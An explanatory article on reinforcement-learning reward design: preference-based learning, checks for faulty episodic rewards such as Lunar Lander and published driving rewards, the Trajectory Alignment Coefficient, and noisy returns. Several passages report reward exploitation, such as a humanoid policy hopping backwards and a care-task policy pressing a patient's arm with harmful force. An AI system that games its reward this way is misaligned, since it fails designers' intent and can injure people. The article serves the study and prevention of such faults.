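# Learning a reward from preferences when an episodic reward is noisy or hard to write

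## Reward, return and learning from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward, which is a numerical signal. Usually a person writes the reward as a formula or a short program. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces or corrects that formula with a model fitted to comparisons. A person repeatedly picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, and the model learns to assign rewards that agree with those choices as closely as possible. The idea took shape in robotics research around 2011. Developers later used it to train chat assistants, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback.

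### A lander scored at touchdown

*Lunar Lander*, a small simulation in Gymnasium, a widely used library of test problems, is a convenient example. A spacecraft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and must land on a pad. The *agent* is the program that steers it. At every time step the agent receives eight numbers (two for position, two for velocity, the angle, the rate of turn, and whether each leg touches the ground) and picks one of four actions: fire the left, main or right engine, or do nothing. Its *policy*, written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action based on those numbers. A policy may involve chance, giving each action a probability. Learning means adjusting the policy. An *episode* is one complete run, which ends when the craft crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest. The simulation cuts off any run that reaches 1,000 steps.

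Gymnasium's version of Lunar Lander has a *hand-written reward* for every step. The reward rises as the craft approaches the pad and slows, and falls as the craft tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, and each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3. On the final step the reward is +100 if the craft has come to rest and −100 if it has crashed or left the screen. If a designer kept only this final reward, the agent would fly for several hundred steps with no reward and then get a single score at the end, called an *episodic reward*. A craft that hovered until the simulation stopped would get 0, which is better than crashing.

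The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with a discount factor γ, a little below 1, that shrinks later rewards. Without discounting, the return of the simplified lander is just its touchdown score. With γ = 0.99, a score of +100 at step 200 counts for about 13 at the start of the episode, and the same score at step 300 for about 5. Discounting therefore favors a quick landing over a slow one, even though the reward has no term for speed.

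The starting push differs between episodes, as does the wind if the user switches it on, so a single policy earns many different returns. Learning algorithms therefore try to maximise the average return, J(π; R) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ at step t, and E is the expected value. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on writing rewards with language models, notes that R is the only part of this expression that carries information about the task. An error in R therefore directly affects the behaviour that the policy learns.

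### The reward and the task objective

Suppose the designer's *task objective* is a gentle, upright landing on the pad that uses little fuel. The touchdown score captures only part of this, because any craft that comes to rest earns +100, whether on the pad or off it. A systematic gap like this between what a reward favours and what the designer wants is *misspecification*, and averaging over more episodes does not reduce it. *Reward noise* makes identical landings earn different scores, as would happen if a faulty leg sensor sometimes reported a soft landing as a crash, giving it −100 instead of +100. Gusts of wind are not reward noise in this sense, because they change the landing itself and the score correctly reflects the change.

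Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, formalized the separation between objective and reward using terms from evolution. A *fitness function* scores the whole history of an agent's life, as reproductive success does for an animal, while the reward function provides the signal the agent learns from along the way. They defined the optimal reward as the one that leads a given learner to the highest expected fitness across the environments it may meet, so the reward need not resemble the fitness function.

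Even when a designer can compute the objective exactly, a different reward can produce better results. Singh and colleagues tested this in a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many of them produced more fitness than the best reward based only on hunger, and all of those penalised thirst. Fitness peaked within a narrow range of penalties, and rewards that favoured avoiding thirst too strongly kept the agent from eating often enough.

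In a longer treatment, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out that the optimal reward can never do worse than the fitness-based one if both are among the candidates. This is true by definition. The grid experiment is informative because it shows why there is a gap between them. A learner with limited time benefits from feedback on steps on the way to the goal. The experiment also had a fitness that a computer could count and a world small enough for nearly exhaustive search, both of which most designers lack.

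Later papers call the general task the *reward design problem*. In the notation of *MLREF*, the designer looks for

R* = arg max F(π_R), over all candidate rewards R,

where π_R is the policy that a given learning algorithm produces when it trains on R, and F measures how well that policy performs the task. The formula makes a reward's quality depend on the algorithm that will train on it, so a good reward for one learner may be a poor one for another. It also makes the search expensive, because to find F for a single candidate someone has to train a policy. F itself need not be a formula. *REvolve* (2024), which treats simulated driving, takes it from people's evaluations of the trained policies.

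Designers mostly work on this problem by hand. They propose a reward, train a policy, watch what it does and revise the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a trade-off that makes this slow. A plain signal of success or failure, like the touchdown score, may match the intention well but come too rarely to learn from. Extra terms for partial progress speed up learning but can pull the policy away from the goal. The paper also gives an example of *reward exploitation*, which is behaviour that scores well on a reward while failing the task objective. In tests with a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward that came with the test. The raters, who were only two of the paper's own authors, judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot earned a comparable score by hopping along facing backwards, which is clearly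 unnatural.

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives four reasons why rewards are hard to write. First, agents exploit them. Second, a reward often has to both define the goal and guide the learner, which are hard to balance. Third, some events, such as the death of a patient, seem to require an infinite penalty, but infinite values break the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite number. Fourth, when several quantities matter, someone has to decide how to weigh them against each other. The lander has a small version of this last problem. In Gymnasium's reward, the penalty for a crash equals the total penalty for firing the main engine for about 330 frames, and it is not obvious what would make that ratio right or wrong.

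### The preference-based loop

Preference-based reinforcement learning asks the designer for judgements in place of these numbers. For the lander the loop runs as follows.

1. **Produce behaviour.** The current policy, which at the start may be close to random, flies some episodes. The software cuts out *segments*, short stretches of observations and actions, and turns them into clips.
2. **Ask which is better.** A *labeller* watches two clips and picks one, or marks them as equal. Each such judgement is a *comparison*. The labeller may be a person, an AI model, or a program that already knows a reward and answers from it, which is a common arrangement in experiments.
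3. **Fit a reward model.** The software adjusts a function that gives a reward to every step, so that the preferred segments tend to have the higher totals. The usual link between totals and choices is a formula called the Bradley–Terry model.
4. **Train and repeat.** An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy on the fitted reward. The improved policy reaches situations that no earlier clip contained, such as the last few metres above the pad, and the labeller compares new clips from there.

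The labeller never gives a number, so the numbers come from the *reward model* in step 3. They rest on the assumption that some reward per step exists whose totals would roughly reproduce the labeller's choices. The match is only rough because people make mistakes, so Wirth and colleagues treat each answer as a random draw, with some probability for either choice. They also describe methods that skip the reward and either fit the policy to the comparisons directly or learn to predict which of two options the expert would prefer. A reward model has the practical advantage that the designer can hand it to a standard learning algorithm in place of the old formula.

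The comparisons in this loop are evidence about the task objective, whereas the reward design problem is to find the reward that trains the best policy. The grid experiment showed that these can differ. If a labeller cared only about eating, the learned reward would resemble the hunger-only reward, which was not the best one. A labeller who also preferred clips in which a thirsty agent walks towards the water would put some of the useful guidance into the reward without thinking about penalties. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) raises the possibility that human judgements may yield a reward that is easier to learn from than the original one. Whether they do so in a given task depends on how the labeller judges clips in which nothing decisive has happened yet.

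### Why judging can be easier than scoring or demonstrating

Comparisons are useful for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write it down or perform it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. A person cannot demonstrate how it should move with their own body, but can tell whether it is doing well. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, make the same point about swarms of robots, for which an expert can hardly design a reward or demonstrate the target behaviour but can often still rank what the robots do. The lander is a milder case. A person can compare two landings by watching them, but to demonstrate a good one they have to work the engines step by step against a random push.

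In learning from comparisons, the agent produces the behaviour and the expert only judges it. Imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning both start from an expert's demonstrations. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy the expert's actions, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations and then trains a policy on that reward.

A mark out of ten contains more information than a comparison, because marks can be turned into a ranking but not the reverse. Wirth and colleagues doubt that experts can reliably convey the extra information. A labeller who gives an early landing a seven has to apply the same standard to hundreds of later landings, even though the policy may have improved greatly by then. Comparing two landings doesn't require a fixed scale. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains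 and equally useful for learning what they preferred.

Judging is also limited to what people can perceive. The raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* watched videos and rated how far each policy had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's scores on a set of robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 on a set of simulated care tasks, such as scratching a patient's arm. The researchers think this is because success in the care tasks depends on things like contact force, which a video hardly shows. One policy that scored well pressed on the patient's arm with over three kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. A clip of the lander clearly shows a tilted descent but may not show the exact speed at touchdown, so a designer who cares about that speed should probably not rely on clips alone.

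### Origins

Two early papers appeared at the same European machine-learning conference in 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag tested their method on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. Their method already used a four-step loop in which the robot demonstrates a candidate policy, the expert ranks it against others, the software learns an estimate of the return from the rankings, and the robot uses the estimate to build new candidates. Johannes Fürnkranz's group presented the other paper, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, as a first step towards combining reinforcement learning with preference learning, the study of how to build predictive models from comparisons. In 2012 Fürnkranz and colleagues studied how to rank the actions available in a given state, comparing single decisions instead of whole runs. In the same year *APRIL* added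 a way to choose which behaviour to show the expert, based on how useful the expert's answer was likely to be. The 2017 survey, whose co-authors included Akrour and Fürnkranz, put these approaches into one framework.

By then the methods worked on small problems. According to Christiano and colleagues, Akrour's studies dealt with small discrete worlds or systems with four degrees of freedom, and assumed the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues kept the basic loop but used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward, which let them take on Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. They also asked people to compare clips of one or two seconds instead of whole runs, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier studies with less than ten times as much human time.

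## Checking whether a hand-written episodic reward can be trusted

A designer who suspects a hand-written reward should find out what is wrong with it before replacing it, because different faults need different fixes. A broken sensor needs repair, while a missing term may need only one more line of code. Roy (2024) observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that many researchers never face this question, since most report results on benchmarks that come with a reward. But in a real application, he considers the choice of reward a major factor in whether the project succeeds.

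### Four faults and how they show

In a game of chance, the same decisions can earn different scores. Suppose a player bets one chip on a hand that wins 60% of the time. The bet gains 0.2 chips on average, but it scores −1 four times in ten, and the standard deviation of a single result is about 0.98 chips, nearly five times the average. Each score is correct, but it depends on a card dealt after the player's last decision. A faulty leg sensor on the lander also makes scores vary, because it misreports the result. The designer can repair the sensor but can't remove the chance from the card game. In both cases, an unchanged policy gets a wide spread of scores, and two policies may swap places from one batch of episodes to the next.

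A score can also be correct and steady but come too late or too rarely to learn from. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, note that much of the value of a drive lies at its end, when the car has or has not reached its destination. Many driving simulations advance in steps of a tenth of a second, so a ten-minute trip has 6,000 steps, and a single score at the end gives little indication of which steps mattered. The symptom is that nearly every early episode gets the same score and the average return stays flat. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, point out that rewards that match a task exactly, such as 1 for success and 0 for anything else, often have this problem. Such a reward may be good for judging a finished policy, and the risk comes from the extra terms that designers add to make it easier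 to learn from.

Most rewards add up several quantities, and the weights can be wrong. In medical treatment the hardest weight to choose is the one for a patient's death, since any finite penalty is arbitrary. It helps to work out what risk a given number accepts. Utility theory gives a rule for this. If outcome A is worse than B and B is worse than C, there is some probability p at which a rational agent is indifferent between having B for certain and gambling on C with probability p and A otherwise:

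G(B) = p · G(C) + (1 − p) · G(A),

where G is the return. Suppose a reward gives 0 for leaving a patient untreated and stable, +10 for a cure and −100 for a death. The two sides are equal at p = 100/110, or about 0.91, so this reward approves any treatment with less than a 9% risk of death. With −10,000 for a death, the limit falls to about 0.1%. A doctor may have no opinion on whether −100 is the right number, but can say whether a 9% risk is acceptable for a given illness.

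The trade-offs an assistive robot must make change from room to room. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes a home robot arm that must avoid objects, give fragile ones a wider berth, and keep a comfortable distance from a person, especially from the head. Typically, changing the reward's weights corrects the behaviour in one environment and breaks it in another. In the paper's user studies, people who wrote a separate reward for each environment took 51% less time on average than people who wrote one reward for all of them. After software combined the separate rewards into one, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour in new environments was 70% smaller than with the single hand-written reward. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in finding one set of weights that works everywhere.

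Finally, a term may be missing, either because nobody thought of it or because nobody can measure it. If a driving reward includes progress but not passenger comfort, the policy may accelerate and brake harshly. Adding a comfort term is not simple. Knox and colleagues consider asking passengers for a rating after each ride, but people's reports of their own experience are biased, and a survey on every trip may be too disruptive. They wonder whether it would be better to record if passengers use the service again. A missing term can also go unnoticed until conditions change. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers make sure a reward works in the training scenarios they have in mind, and the same reward may then produce bad behaviour on a new type of terrain. Ratner and colleagues give the example of a car whose designer had clear weather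 in mind and never specified that it should slow down on a wet road. One can detect a missing term when people watch behaviour that earned a high return and dislike it, provided they can see the missing quantity. The care robot that pressed on a patient's arm with three kilonewtons would be hard to catch this way, because force is hard to see.

### What published driving rewards would approve

Researchers publish their rewards, so outsiders can check them. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began. They studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the authors, and developed eight checks. Only the check for learnable loopholes depends on watching trained agents.

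| Check | Question for the designer | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome? | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; 2 more arguable |
| Preference order | Does the reward rank two episodes as people clearly would? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | What chance of failure does the reward accept? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager's estimated rate |
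| Learnable loopholes | Does bad behaviour that agents learn raise the return? | One mild case, a racing car that clung to the centre of the track |
| Missing terms | Does the reward omit an outcome that matters? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Redundant terms | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count; a crash penalty and a repair bill would overlap |
| Trial and error | Did the designer tune the reward until the agent did well? | Yes, for all 8 teams that described their process |
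| Incomplete description | Does the paper give the full reward, discount, ending conditions and step length? | 9 of the 10 papers left something out |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a real fault. The other four only give reason to look more closely.

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards that guide the learner towards good behaviour, on top of those for the outcomes the designer wants. The driving papers rewarded cars for overtaking, staying near the middle of the lane and steering straight, and penalised them for changing lanes. These rules of thumb for good driving are sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Some shaping methods are proven to leave the best policy unchanged. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping, and none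 of those eight discussed such a guarantee or separated the shaping from the true reward.

The preference check compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point per metre of progress and 0.05 points per km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 points when the car has fully left its lane and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route at 60 km/h, a car that leaves its lane and crashes halfway earns 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501 points. Staying parked earns 0, and completing the trip earns 1,003.

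An agent that could drive perfectly would still do so under this reward, because completing the trip earns the most. The fault matters for an agent that cannot yet drive well, because setting off and crashing earns more than not setting off. Of the nine rewards for which the comparison was possible, seven had this fault, although one of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

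The other two rewards ranked the parked car first, so the researchers used the indifference rule to find how often a car could crash before driving scored worse than staying still. The first reward, for crossing an intersection, subtracted 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, and added 1 for reaching the other side. Under their assumptions, a crash returned −10.1, waiting until time ran out returned −1, and a successful crossing returned 0.8. The indifference point is therefore p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, or about five successful crossings per crash, which is one crash every 0.11 km. For the second reward, the strictest of the nine, the indifference point was one crash every 1.02 km. By the researchers' rough estimate, a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about 2,000 times less often than that. (The paper lists a crash return of −516 for this second reward, but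 the reward's formula gives about −2,342, and the 1.02 km follows from the latter.)

These rewards might be defended as meant for training, not deployment, because a heavy crash penalty can teach an agent that drives poorly to stay still, and it then stops learning. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but suggest other ways to avoid it. The designer could start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or set the true crash penalty first, then begin training with a lower one and raise it to the full value as the driving improves.

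All of these returns are estimates, because the researchers often had to assume a one-kilometre route and a typical speed, and they left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. For the CARLA reward at least, the conclusion does not depend on these choices. Discounting would shrink the penalties for the crash more than the rewards for progress before it, and a longer route would make crashing even more rewarding.

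Even a reward term that looks natural can fail to match what people want. For example, if a taxi is rewarded for the fraction of the route it completes, one that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second taxi for their own commutes. They also point out that breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time and perhaps prison, with no agreed way to add these up. One possible answer is to express everything in money. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020 to price small changes in the risk of death. Knox and colleagues did not build such a reward, so its practical merits are still unknown.

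### Tuning by trial and error

All eight teams that described their reward design process to Knox and colleagues worked in much the same way. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, watched it, and adjusted the weights or terms until the agent learned to drive acceptably. This is a small sample from one field, but the researchers suspect from informal conversations that the practice is common elsewhere too.

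Trial and error can remove faults from a reward, but it can also hide them. The designer sees how the reward performs only with a particular learning algorithm, length of training and set of roads. A weight that compensates for a weakness in the algorithm looks good, but may do harm once the designer switches algorithms or trains for longer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) call this *reward overfitting* in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, by analogy with a statistical model that fits the quirks of its data. It also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the reward has been adjusted to suit the one used during tuning.

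Booth and colleagues looked directly for overfitting in a controlled observation study, in which experts designed rewards under conditions meant to resemble their usual work. They found evidence that the experts overfit. The study's test-bed was small. According to Muslimani and colleagues, practitioners struggled to specify a good reward even for the grid world of food and water that Singh and colleagues introduced.

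The study also found that the experts tended to judge each combination of state and action separately, by how good it was compared with the others. This is a mistake because a learning algorithm maximises the sum over the whole episode, and step rewards that look sensible individually can have a bad sum. Suppose the lander's designer gives 0.2 points for every step that the craft spends upright above the pad, which seems modest next to 100 for landing. A craft that collects this bonus from the start and lands at step 300 earns 60 + 100 = 160 points, while one that hovers until the simulation stops at step 1,000 earns 200. The designer would need to add up the rewards for a complete episode to see the problem.

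This criticism is in some tension with the reward design problem, which defines the best reward as the one that trains a given learner best, so fitting the reward to the algorithm is the whole aim. The two views are compatible if the designer uses separate functions to measure the task and to help a particular learner, and adjusts only the second to suit the learner. Knox and colleagues don't object to tuning a shaping reward by trial and error once the designer has declared it separately. They also accept changes to the task measure when the designer has watched an agent and learned something new about what the task requires. If one formula serves both purposes, a change that helps the learner also changes the standard for judging it.

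### A test that needs little or no training

Designers usually test a reward by training a policy on it and watching the result. This is slow, and as the overfitting results suggest, it tests the reward and the algorithm together. Most of the faults above can be found with faster checks that need some recorded episodes and one or two policies.

1. **Measure the spread.** Freeze one policy, run it many times from the same start, and compute the mean and standard deviation of the returns. Then score a single recorded episode several times, if the scoring can be repeated. Variation in the repeated scores comes from the scoring alone, while variation across runs also includes chance events in the task.
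2. **Count the different scores.** Run an untrained policy for a hundred episodes. If all of them get the same score, the learner will have nothing to work with at first.
3. **Order pairs by eye.** Choose pairs of episodes, watch them without seeing the scores, and note which is better. Then compute the returns and mark every pair that the reward orders the other way.
4. **Work out the accepted risk.** Take a safe default, a success and a failure, and solve for the indifference point.
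5. **List what is missing.** Write down every outcome that matters to anyone affected by the task, and look for each of them in the formula.

Suppose the leg sensor used for the touchdown score reports one soft landing in ten as a crash. A policy that always lands softly then has a mean score of 80 and a standard deviation of 60. A policy that really crashes one time in ten has a mean of 62. The gap of 18 is less than a third of the standard deviation, so a few episodes will not reliably show which policy is better. If the recording contains the sensor's wrong reading, scoring it again would not reveal the fault, so the designer has to compare the score with something independent, such as a video of the landing.

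The choice of pairs matters more than their number. Two ordinary landings may differ so little that no one has a firm opinion, so a disagreement there means little. Episodes in which the agent does nothing, crashes early, succeeds slowly or escapes by luck are more useful to include. If an agent has already learned an odd habit, Knox and colleagues suggest estimating the return of an episode that contains the habit and of the same episode changed just enough to remove it. If the version with the habit has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

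When outcomes are random, the designer can compare gambles as well as single episodes. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Anyone who would rather stay parked than accept a 10% chance of a crash disagrees with this reward, even though it ranks the three individual outcomes correctly.

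### Scoring the agreement

The third check gives a list of agreements and disagreements. Muslimani and colleagues turn such a list into a single number, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC), based on a standard statistic for comparing rankings called Kendall's tau-b. The formula is

TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)].

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The result ranges from −1, when the reward reverses every judgement, to 1, when it matches them all.

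With 8 agreements, 2 disagreements and no ties, TAC is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If the reward instead gives equal returns to one of the pairs it had ordered correctly, there are 7 agreements, 2 disagreements and 1 tie in the reward only, so TAC is (7 − 2)/√(10 × 9) = 5/9.49, or about 0.53. A tie lowers TAC less than a disagreement on the same pair, which would have reduced it to 0.4. This matters for rare rewards such as the touchdown score, which gives every crash the same −100 and so ties many pairs that a person can tell apart.

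TAC requires only a person's judgements, not a correct reward to compare against. Muslimani and colleagues prove that it does not change when the designer multiplies the reward by a positive constant or applies *potential-based shaping*, which changes the reward but keeps the best policy the same. The shaping result assumes that the episodes start from the same distribution of states. Otherwise, shaping could raise one episode's return above another's merely because they began in different states.

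The coefficient weights every pair equally, so a reward that orders nine easy pairs correctly but ranks a fatal crash above a parked car still scores 0.8. It is best to read each disagreement as well as count them. A score from a few pairs is also imprecise. If ten pairs were a random sample, 8 agreements would give a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97% for the true agreement rate, which corresponds to a TAC from about −0.1 to 0.95.

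### Does the score help people write better rewards?

Muslimani and colleagues first tested TAC with 11 practitioners, who chose between finished rewards for the food-and-water grid. With TAC, they chose a reward that trained a good policy 41% more often than with the reward functions alone, and 82% preferred having it. However, choosing between two finished rewards is much easier than writing one.

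In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave each of 11 practitioners the harder task of setting the eight weights of a Lunar Lander reward to match an expert's preferences. All 11 had a master's degree or doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their work. The expert, one of the paper's authors, had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. Whenever a participant changed a weight, the software recomputed the return of both episodes in each pair. Six participants also saw the TAC score. The other five could have counted the agreements themselves, so the study measured only the benefit of having the count summarised.

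The researchers then trained agents on each final reward and recorded how often the craft touched down with at least one leg on the pad, over 125 test flights per reward. The average success rate was 63% with TAC and 20% without. Without TAC, one of the five rewards led to a landing on the pad 99% of the time, and the other four never did. With TAC, four of the six rewards reached 60% or more, one reached 17% and one never succeeded.

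The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.042. The test was one-sided, meaning that it counted only results in favour of TAC as evidence. An exact calculation from the 11 individual success rates gives 0.045 for a one-sided test and 0.09 for a two-sided one, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is also fragile, because the one-sided value would have been 0.11 if the participant whose reward reached 60% had scored zero. The study gives some evidence that TAC helps, but the sample is too small to show by how much.

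In this small group of rewards, a low TAC was a good warning of failure, but a moderately high one did not guarantee success. The three rewards with a TAC below 0.5 all failed completely, and the three at 0.75 or above all succeeded at least 60% of the time. Between 0.61 and 0.73, the TAC predicted very little. Of the five rewards in that range, two almost always succeeded, two never did, and one succeeded in 17% of flights.

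The reward that reached 17% shows why agreement may not be enough. Its author gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and set every other weight to zero. The reward had a TAC of 0.73, but the agents seldom landed on the pad. They may have received the points too rarely to learn from them, or they may have learned to land safely somewhere else, because the reward had no term for the pad. The designer would have to check where the craft landed to tell which happened.

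Participants with TAC reported about 30% less mental workload, averaged over a standard questionnaire. They made only slightly fewer adjustments, 44 on average against 50 in the other group. Individual counts ranged from 5 to 89 across the two groups, and the person who made five adjustments wrote a reward that succeeded on every flight. Muslimani and colleagues concluded that tuning by hand remains laborious even with the score, and then developed Soft-TAC, a version that lets software fit the weights directly to the comparisons.

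## What comparisons can and cannot do about a noisy return

If the checks show that the same policy's score varies widely between episodes, a designer might try to avoid the noise by asking which of two episodes is better instead of how good each one is. Whether this helps depends partly on whether the errors in the score average out.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

If each reward contains an error ηₜ whose average is zero whatever the agent does, a policy's average return is

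J(π; R + η) = J(π; R) + E[Σₜ γᵗ ηₜ] = J(π; R).

Zero-mean noise doesn't change any policy's average return, so the best policy is still the best. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows that if the noise is also independent, it leaves the average update unchanged in REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm that makes an action more likely when a high return follows it. Individual updates become more variable, however, so the learner needs more episodes, or the designer can pay for less noisy rewards, for example by averaging rewards from several annotators.

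A systematic error depends on the behaviour and is the same every time. *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization* (2026) tests a learning algorithm against both random and systematic error. One test adds a fresh random number to every reward, and the other adds a fixed bump of extra reward around one group of actions. Averaging a thousand rewards for the same action would shrink the random error about thirtyfold but leave the bump unchanged. If the bump is tall enough, the action with the highest average reward is no longer the best one.

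A random fault can also have a systematic part. The lander's faulty leg sensor cuts the average score of a soft landing from 100 to 80 but leaves a crash at −100, so a soft landing still scores higher than a crash. But suppose that in a strong wind the craft would land softly 52% of the time and crash otherwise, and that it could instead hover for a score of 0. With correct scores, trying to land averages 0.52 × 100 − 0.48 × 100 = 4 points. With the faulty sensor it averages 0.52 × 80 − 0.48 × 100 = −6.4, so the agent learns to hover.

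This can't happen when there are only two outcomes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training in which an automatic checker passes or fails each answer and sometimes makes mistakes. The effect of these mistakes depends on the share of right answers the checker passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. If this difference is positive, training ends in the same place as with a perfect checker, but takes longer. For example, a checker that passes 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones has a difference of 0.5, and training needs about twice as many steps. If the difference is negative, training favours wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) found a similar slowdown in simulations that replaced a share of the episode ratings with random ones.

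Even when noise leaves the best policy unchanged, a learner may fail to find it. *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave agents a choice between an option whose rewards varied but were better on average and one that always gave zero reward. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. They started with correct estimates and chose the better option, but all eventually switched to the zero option and never switched back. A run of low rewards can push the estimate for the better option below zero, and an agent that stops trying that option gets no new rewards to correct the estimate.

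### A comparison computed from two scores

If a program compares two episodes by picking the one with the higher return, the comparison contains no information that wasn't already in the returns. This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, a result in information theory that no calculation on a set of data can add information about the quantity the data measure.

For example, if policy A has a true average return of 10 and policy B has 8, and each episode's return has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 5, the difference between one return from A and one from B has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 5√2, or about 7.07. A therefore has the higher return in Φ(2/7.07) = 61% of pairs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

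A designer who averages the scores and wants a 95% chance of ranking A first needs

n = (1.645 × 7.07 / 2)² ≈ 34 episodes per policy.

A designer who records only the winner of each pair and takes a majority vote needs

n = 1.645² × 0.611 × 0.389 / 0.111² ≈ 52 pairs,

which is half as many episodes again. Comparing every episode of A with every episode of B, instead of using each episode once, lowers the number to about 35 per policy. That is nearly as good as averaging, but not better.

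The same limit applies to learning a whole policy. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) showed that a method for learning from preferences between episodes can also solve problems where the agent gets a single yes-or-no score per episode. Learning from preferences is therefore at least as hard, in the worst case, as learning from those scores.

### A judge who sees the behaviour

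A person who watches the episodes has evidence that the score lacks, so the information argument does not apply to them. Someone watching a video can see that a landing was soft even though the sensor recorded a crash. Suppose a viewer picks the better policy from one pair of clips 75% of the time, while picking the one with the higher score is right 61% of the time. If the viewer's errors are independent, nine pairs are enough for a 95% chance that the majority of the viewer's choices are right.

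People's scores and comparisons also contain different errors. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) concluded in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that the information argument for scores being at least as informative as comparisons holds for people only if they compare two things by first scoring each one, which they do not seem to do.

The fuller version of the study, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), describes seven tasks on a crowdsourcing site. The researchers recruited 100 workers for each task and randomly assigned them to give numbers or compare pairs. They turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. Workers who compared the areas of circles directly were wrong 6% of the time, against 17% for comparisons derived from numbers. For the pitch of piano notes, the error rates were 20% and 29%. The differences were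 smaller for people's ages (13% and 17%), distances between cities (17% and 20%) and counts of spelling mistakes (40% and 42%).

Two tasks had no correct answers, so the researchers measured how often workers disagreed. Comparing led to slightly less disagreement than scoring about the relevance of search results, and slightly more about advertising taglines. Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks, by 27% to 56%. Some of the gaps in accuracy are uncertain, since the 2014 version reported an error rate of 46% for scored distances, more than twice the later figure.

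Even if comparisons contain fewer errors than scores, each one provides less information, so the error rate alone does not settle which method is better. In the mathematical model that Shah and colleagues used, the squared error of the final estimates shrinks in proportion to the number of answers under both methods. The better choice therefore depends on how noisy each type of answer is and how widely the items differ, not on the number of answers. The theory leaves a wide range of cases undecided, because the bounds in the 2014 version guarantee that comparing is better only if the noise in scores has a standard deviation at least nine times that in comparisons. For practical use, Shah and colleagues suggest collecting a few answers of both types on items with known values to measure the noise directly.

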